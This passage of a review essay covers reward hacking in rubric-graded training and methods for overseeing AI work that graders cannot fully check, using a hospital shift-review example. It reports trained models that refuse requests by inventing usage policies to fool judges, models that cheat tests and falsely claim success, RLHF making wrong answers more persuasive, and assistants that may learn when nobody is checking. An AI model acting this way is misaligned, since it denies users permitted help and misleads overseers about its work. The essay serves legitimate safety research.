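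A stronger judge was the most effective remedy Mahmoud and colleagues tested. It prevented the rise in wrong credits and reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But *Rubric Dropout* used its stronger judge only for occasional checks because it costs about 20 times as much as the training judge.

A better judge can also make hacking harder to detect. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. On fixed answers, the two kinds agreed with the standard almost equally well.

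When policies were trained with the judges that answered at once, their scores from those judges rose but their scores from the standard later fell, which is the usual sign of hacking. Policies trained with the reasoning judges earned high scores from both, so by that test they were a success.

The trained models had learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and then declare the refusal appropriate. This fooled both the standard judge and GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a model built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 percent of comparisons by writing such refusals. Checking a training judge against a stronger one therefore reveals only the mistakes that the two don't share, though a person who read a few of these answers would have spotted the problem at once.

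### Changing the reward during training

*Rubric Dropout* is designed to make a fixed rubric harder to exploit. At each training step, a program ignores a random selection of the criteria, usually 30 to 50 percent, and scores every answer in a group on the rest. Meeting any one criterion therefore doesn't earn the policy a reward every time. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the results on questions from other datasets. These are Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

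| | Peak score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Stopping at the peak with the full rubric would have produced a better model than continuing to train with dropout. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't afford a stronger judge to locate the peak. The comparison rests on one run per setting.

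The benefit is limited, probably because dropping half the criteria halves every answer's lead over its group on average, and GRPO cancels any scaling that applies to the whole group. Training therefore still pushes the policy in the same direction, with added noise that is greatest for answers whose lead depends on a single criterion. That noise should slow the learning of shortcuts that satisfy one criterion, but training still rewards them.

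Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect further. If two criteria measure the same thing and the program drops each half the time, at least one remains three times in four. Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, and it raised Claude's scores further at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguish between answers did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, scoring 27.0 in medicine against 28.2. The policy may be learning to exploit those same criteria.

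Penalties for faults address the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested a method called Dynalize. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers and their scores, looks for a bad habit that the reward seems to encourage, and writes a penalty for it. A judge then checks every answer for the listed habits and subtracts 0.5 points for each one it finds.

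Unlike dropout, penalties clearly improved the peak score as well as the final one. Without penalties, a counselling policy's score on an outside test peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.39 late in training. With them, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. In creative writing, the score fell from 58.9 to 56.0 without penalties and from 62.1 to 60.8 with them. Without penalties, almost every story also ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

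This is encouraging, but the main reward came from a preference reward model, so the method may work differently with a rubric. It also depends on a model detecting the habit. The closest evidence on rubrics comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where removing the faults that cancel a group of criteria lowered the score from 36.8 to 34.5, a small difference compared with the variation between training runs. Developers can also repair a rubric before training, as *RubricArmor* does, but they can't foresee every habit that training will produce.

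### Stopping in time

If quality peaks and then falls, a developer could stop training at the peak, but the training score doesn't show when that is. In the weak-judge runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training score was highest at or near the end, long after the panel's score had peaked. As a substitute for the training score, they propose the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge.

The policy first writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric:

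gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it.

The averages are per token (a word or part of a word). If they are −1.3 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.4, so a typical token is about two-thirds as likely without the rubric as with it. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric without being prompted with it. If the gap starts to widen again, the policy is drifting away from the rubric even though the judge's scores are still rising.

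Within each run, the gap had a correlation of .91 to .97 with the panel's score, and the two always peaked within 100 steps of each other. On medical questions with the weak judge, stopping when the gap was smallest gave a panel score at most 0.13 points (out of 100) below the true peak, while training to the end gave a score 0.45 to 1.81 points below it. Stopping early helped a little, but using a better judge helped more. The policy trained with the weak judge scored 29.3 on HealthBench at its best, below the 31.6 that the strong judge's policy scored at the end of training.

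Another approach is to search the training logs for hacking. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares answers from early and late in training and looks for habits that have spread. Over the six CHERRL runs with hacking, its estimate of when the hacking began was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step separately, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The comparison included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

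The self-internalization gap can't detect a fault in the rubric because it measures only how closely the policy follows the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap was still shrinking at the last checkpoint. But when the panel graded without the rubric, it rated that checkpoint a full point worse than the original model.

Sometimes there may be no good time to stop training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated its medical training and tested the model along the way. The score on the physicians' separate criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. A penalty for moving away from the original model prevented the fall only when it was strong enough to keep the policy from learning much.

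## When the grader knows less than the author

A stronger judge can reduce reward hacking, but a developer training the strongest model available has no stronger judge to use. People can't always grade the work instead, because it may be too technical for them to check.

Suppose a hospital wants to move its nurses from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts and asks an AI agent to review the research on medication errors. The agent finds ten studies and concludes that longer shifts don't cause more errors. The head of nursing, who has to approve the review, knows the wards well but has little training in statistics. The agent doesn't mention that all ten studies counted only errors that nurses reported themselves. Exhausted nurses may notice fewer of their own mistakes, so the studies could have missed real harm.

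### Five premises

Bowkis and colleagues worry about a more dangerous kind of review, in which AI agents assess whether the next AI system is safe to deploy and people approve the assessment. They argue that this could lead to confident but mistaken approvals even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. In general terms, the argument goes like this:

1. Some important tasks have no clear criteria for success.
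2. On some of those tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong.
3. Training a model to win approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
4. Related models make related errors, so one is a weak check on another.
5. Approval and agreement can therefore rise while the work becomes no more correct.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, that crisp tasks differ from fuzzy ones, but some people think reviewers can measure more of a fuzzy task than the premise suggests. In an online discussion of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, a commenter who tests physical AI systems argues that reviewers can at least measure whether the tests covered the situations that matter. The head of nursing could list the wards and shift patterns in the ten studies and see which are missing. But as the commenter concedes, good coverage doesn't show that anyone measured the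 right thing.

For the second premise, Bowkis and colleagues rely mostly on the history of science. There is also some evidence from people who rate AI answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that raters' inconsistencies in two datasets leaned in a particular direction. For 18.6 percent of prompts, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful. Nobody knows which set of verdicts was correct, so this shows that the verdicts can depend on which raters are included, but not that they are wrong.

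The third premise follows almost from arithmetic alone. Suppose the agent's first 100 reviews contain 20 errors and reviewers notice 15. If training removes exactly those 15, reviewers catch none of the 5 that remain. The reviews are now more accurate, but checking them has become useless. The work would get worse only if the model learned to disguise errors it used to make openly, or to make new ones that win approval.

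Models sometimes pass off unfinished work as finished. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples. The developers could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible. Reviewers may also overlook mistakes that no human researcher would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

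The fourth premise has good support, since Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Pieces of evidence can also share a weakness, which matters a great deal for the shift review. Suppose a sound study would find no increase in errors 80 percent of the time if long shifts are safe and 40 percent of the time if they are harmful. If the hospital starts with even odds and ten independent studies all find no increase, the chance that long shifts are harmful falls to 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that self-reporting hides the harm, making every study as likely to find no increase if long shifts are harmful as if they are safe. After the same ten studies, the chance that long shifts are harmful is about 9 percent, and a hundred more studies of the same kind would barely lower it.

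The fifth premise is only that approval can rise without correctness, and some readers doubt that people would be fooled for long. Another commenter in the same discussion expects people to notice that AI research contains errors and to trust all of it less. Millions of AI-written papers might then persuade people no more than thousands of human ones would, so the main harm would be wasted work rather than false confidence. That seems plausible for research in general, but trusting every study less does little to correct for a flaw they all share. If the head of nursing counted the ten studies as only five, the estimated chance of harm would still be 3 percent, a third of what it should be.

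### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a model on a reward that predicts human preferences.) The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct, and could run their own tests.

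| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. After training, the reading model backed its wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the students thought of.

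The readers started at a disadvantage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training program cut the passages so short that about 87 percent of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could only reward it for how convincing its answers sounded.

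Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model after restoring the passages, switching to a newer model and making some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing passages. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, although the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

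Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, to make the evaluation realistic. They have a point, since the head of nursing may never open the ten studies. But the agent has read them, whereas the model in the experiment often lacked the information it needed to answer correctly. The corrected run suggests that when the author and the reward model both have the evidence, being right is often the easiest way to earn the reward.

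More recent work measures something different but also finds that responses can gain approval while becoming less honest. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to over 80 percent, while four kinds of misleading language became more common. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words increased by 9.8 percent and paltering (misleading people with true statements) by 4.1 percent. These figures don't measure how many false claims people accepted. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines how preference data can push a model towards agreeing with its users. Together, the studies make it likely that training on approval can make errors more persuasive, but none gives a reliable estimate of how much.

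### Judging is often easier than doing

Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI, argues in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is generally easier than generation. Most people can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play well. Leike also cites NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12. When two committees judged the same papers, they still agreed on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject.

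That figure needs correcting for chance. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees choosing at random would agree on 62.5 percent of them, so a 77 percent agreement rate gives a kappa of only .39. The reviewers clearly do better than guessing, but they may share mistaken ideas about what makes a good paper.

The principle holds for much of the shift review. Checking that the agent has quoted a study correctly takes a minute, while finding and summarising ten studies could take a person weeks. But to notice a weakness that all the studies share, the grader needs an idea that the agent didn't supply. Leike accepts that the principle has exceptions, especially when an author is trying to hide something. For example, somebody can plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who doesn't know this trick will miss it. Leike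 also leaves open how much easier judging is than doing the work when there is no feedback from the real world, such as when a reviewer judges code without running it.

Leike adds that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, human researchers would also struggle to convince one another. Bowkis and colleagues agree that human research contains systematic errors, but argue that AI research will be harder to check because training optimises it for approval and agents can produce far more of it than people have time to read.

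Another reply is that science corrects its mistakes by trial and error. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this works well in physics, where many hypotheses are easy to test, but less well in psychology. Trial and error works only if later results expose the mistake and the harm from making it once is tolerable. If the hospital adopts long shifts and keeps counting reported errors, the number may fall because tired nurses report less, and the change will look like a success. If observers count the errors instead, the hospital can discover the problem and reverse the change, although some patients may already have been harmed.

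A decision about a dangerous AI system may be impossible to reverse. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin points out that research on making AI more capable doesn't face the same obstacle, because bad ideas eventually produce poor benchmark results. Capabilities research could therefore advance faster than safety research.

### People and models that catch different errors

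A reviewer can be useful without being better than the model overall. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI rater check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. The researchers used its most common verdict as its rating and the share of runs that gave that verdict as a measure of confidence.

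The AI rater judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6 percent for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. Accuracy rose to 91.3 percent when the people could also see the AI's search results and the passages it had selected as evidence.

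Some of that last gain may have come from practice, since the people who had this help could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, more practised people with no help reached 90.3 percent in combination with the AI, and seeing the evidence no longer improved their accuracy.

When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as its evidence, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly but worse on those it had got wrong. In the experiment that compared nine kinds of help, only the evidence with the search results significantly raised accuracy, from 69.3 to 73.3 percent. A hospital that wants an independent opinion should therefore show the head of nursing the studies before the agent's conclusion.

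Jain and colleagues got these gains by sending people the cases where the AI was unsure. By their figures, the AI made about 236 errors, and more than half were in sentences it was confident about, which weren't sent to people to correct. The flaw in the shift review would probably be missed in the same way, because ten studies with the same result give the agent good reason to be confident.

### Critiques

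A developer can have a model list possible flaws for people to check. If the list included the fact that all ten studies relied on nurses' own reports, the head of nursing would probably see the problem at once. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* reports that model-written critiques helped people find 50 percent more flaws than they found unaided. But the task was summarisation, which people could already do fairly well without help.

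Researchers can measure whether critiques help on harder work by planting flaws in it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes a trial in which a subtle flaw is added to a copy of each real answer. Evaluators see either the original or the flawed copy, with or without help from a model. The researchers know where each flaw is, so they can count how many the evaluators find. In the shift review, they might change one study's result from an increase in errors to a decrease.

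A member of Leike's audience worried that the assistant might recognise signs of editing instead of the flaw. Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones. Researchers can only plant weaknesses that someone has already thought of, such as a wrong number in a review, and the weaknesses nobody has thought of matter most when the reviewer knows less than the author.

A critic might also detect a flaw without reporting it. Researchers can test for this by comparing how well a model recognises flawed answers with how well it describes their flaws. Leike reports that the gap was surprisingly small but didn't shrink as models got larger. Jain and colleagues note that a later critic, CriticGPT, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. If that pattern holds for harder work, the head of nursing will depend on the critic's judgement about which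 flaws matter.

### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Each has an incentive to expose the weakest step in the other's case, so the judge may need to settle only one disputed point to reach the right verdict.

In the shift review, one model might object that tired nurses report fewer errors. The other might reply that nurses on 8-hour shifts miss errors too, so the comparison is still fair. The remaining question is whether reporting drops further on longer shifts. That is much easier for the head of nursing to judge than whether the whole review is sound, but if nobody has measured it, the head of nursing can only guess. And if the two models share a blind spot, neither will raise the objection.

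The evidence for debate is mixed. According to Jain and colleagues, earlier experiments found that it helps only when the debaters know something that the judge doesn't. In their own experiment, people saw one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. They judged accuracy no better than people without help, and worse than people who saw only the evidence and search results. Seeing both arguments did stop them from relying too heavily on the AI. But the two sides never answered each other, so the experiment is weak evidence about debates that narrow a dispute over several rounds.

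### Splitting the work

A developer can also divide a task into parts that people can judge. One version is recursive reward modelling, in which people train an assistant on tasks they can check, then use it to help them check harder ones. For example, someone who can't review a whole codebase can confirm individual bugs that an assistant finds. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes repeating the process, with each assistant helping to evaluate the next. It is hard to know when to trust an assistant, because the more advanced ones do work that people can't check directly, and an assistant might learn to recognise when nobody can check it.

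The agent could divide the shift review into ten reports and let the head of nursing check each one against its study. These checks would catch misquoted numbers and studies that never compared the two shift lengths. But all ten reports could be accurate and the conclusion still wrong, because the shared weakness matters only when someone combines the reports.

Bowkis and colleagues see this as the main gap in existing methods, which mostly assume that combining the parts is easy. Asking the agent to pick the two or three most important studies would simplify the combining, but the reviewer would have to trust its choice. They also note that some parts will still require difficult judgements, such as how much under-reporting matters. Splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider how often that is true in safety research an open question.

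In January 2026, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though they were the focus of its work on helping people supervise AI for much of 2025. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labels don't benefit from reasoning. He thinks automating safety research may still be possible, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas.

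### Training on easier work

A developer who can't grade the hard work could train the model on easier work and hope that what it learns carries over. The hospital's agent could practise on old reviews whose conclusions a large trial later confirmed or refuted. It might learn to look for problems in how studies measure outcomes, but it might also learn simpler habits, such as trusting large studies, that happened to give the right answer for those reviews.

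When researchers have the correct answers, they can measure how well this works. A common measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (strong model trained by a weak grader − weak grader) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak grader).

If a weak grader is right 60 percent of the time, and a strong model is right 80 percent of the time after training on its grades and 90 percent after training on correct answers, the weak grades produced 20 of the possible 30 points of improvement, a PGR of .67. But calculating PGR requires correct answers, so a good result on checkable tasks is only indirect evidence about tasks that no one can check. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about honesty. A model that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests may get no better at designing a test that reveals whether another model is honest, particularly if the existing tests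 are poor.

### Three challenges and two hopes

Another approach, called unsupervised elicitation, uses no correct answers. It tries to extract what a model already treats as true, for example by looking for judgements that are consistent with one another. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods, along with training on easier tasks. They used the 8-billion and 70-billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1.

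Several of the methods use a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity. The researchers give the model a statement followed by "yes", then the same statement followed by "no", and compare the activity. Contrast-consistent search looks for a pattern that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. The easy-to-hard method trains the probe on labelled examples of which number is larger, then applies it to harder tasks. Bootstrapped prompting has the model label some examples, then use those labels to guide the next round.

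The first challenge was a feature that stands out more to the model than truth does. The researchers added a character to school mathematics problems who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, and the accuracy of most methods fell by over 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. When the researchers asked the model which political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted the statements more by political leaning than by accuracy. In the shift review, a probe could easily pick up whether a claim matches what most nurses believe about long shifts.

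The second challenge was a lopsided training set. The researchers asked the methods to separate malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones when 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe. They measured AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing scores .50. Only the easy-to-hard probe scored above .75. It reached .87 with the larger model, probably partly because it never used the lopsided examples, but only .67 with the smaller one. Some probes did surprisingly well on mathematics when every training example was wrong, but worse when every example was right.

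For the third challenge, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. Some methods separated right from wrong mathematics well, with an AUROC above .80, but every one was roughly as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. Bootstrapped prompting marked all the liberal answers as correct. A hospital that relied on such a score could mistake a value judgement for an established fact, for example when deciding how much extra risk is acceptable to give nurses more days off.

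Two approaches seemed promising. The first combined many probes, in case at least one of them tracked the truth, and the second combined unsupervised elicitation with training on easier tasks. Both sometimes helped. For example, one kind of combined probe avoided sorting the political statements by political leaning. But no method did reliably well on all three challenges.

The models in the study answered without first reasoning in writing, and none of the methods retrained the model, though retraining might work better. The mix of school mathematics and politics was also artificial, and some methods merely learned to tell the two subjects apart. But the researchers could see these failures only because they had the correct answers. A hospital using the same methods on the shift review would see only a confident score, and might not learn that the score was wrong until someone counted the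 errors on the ward.
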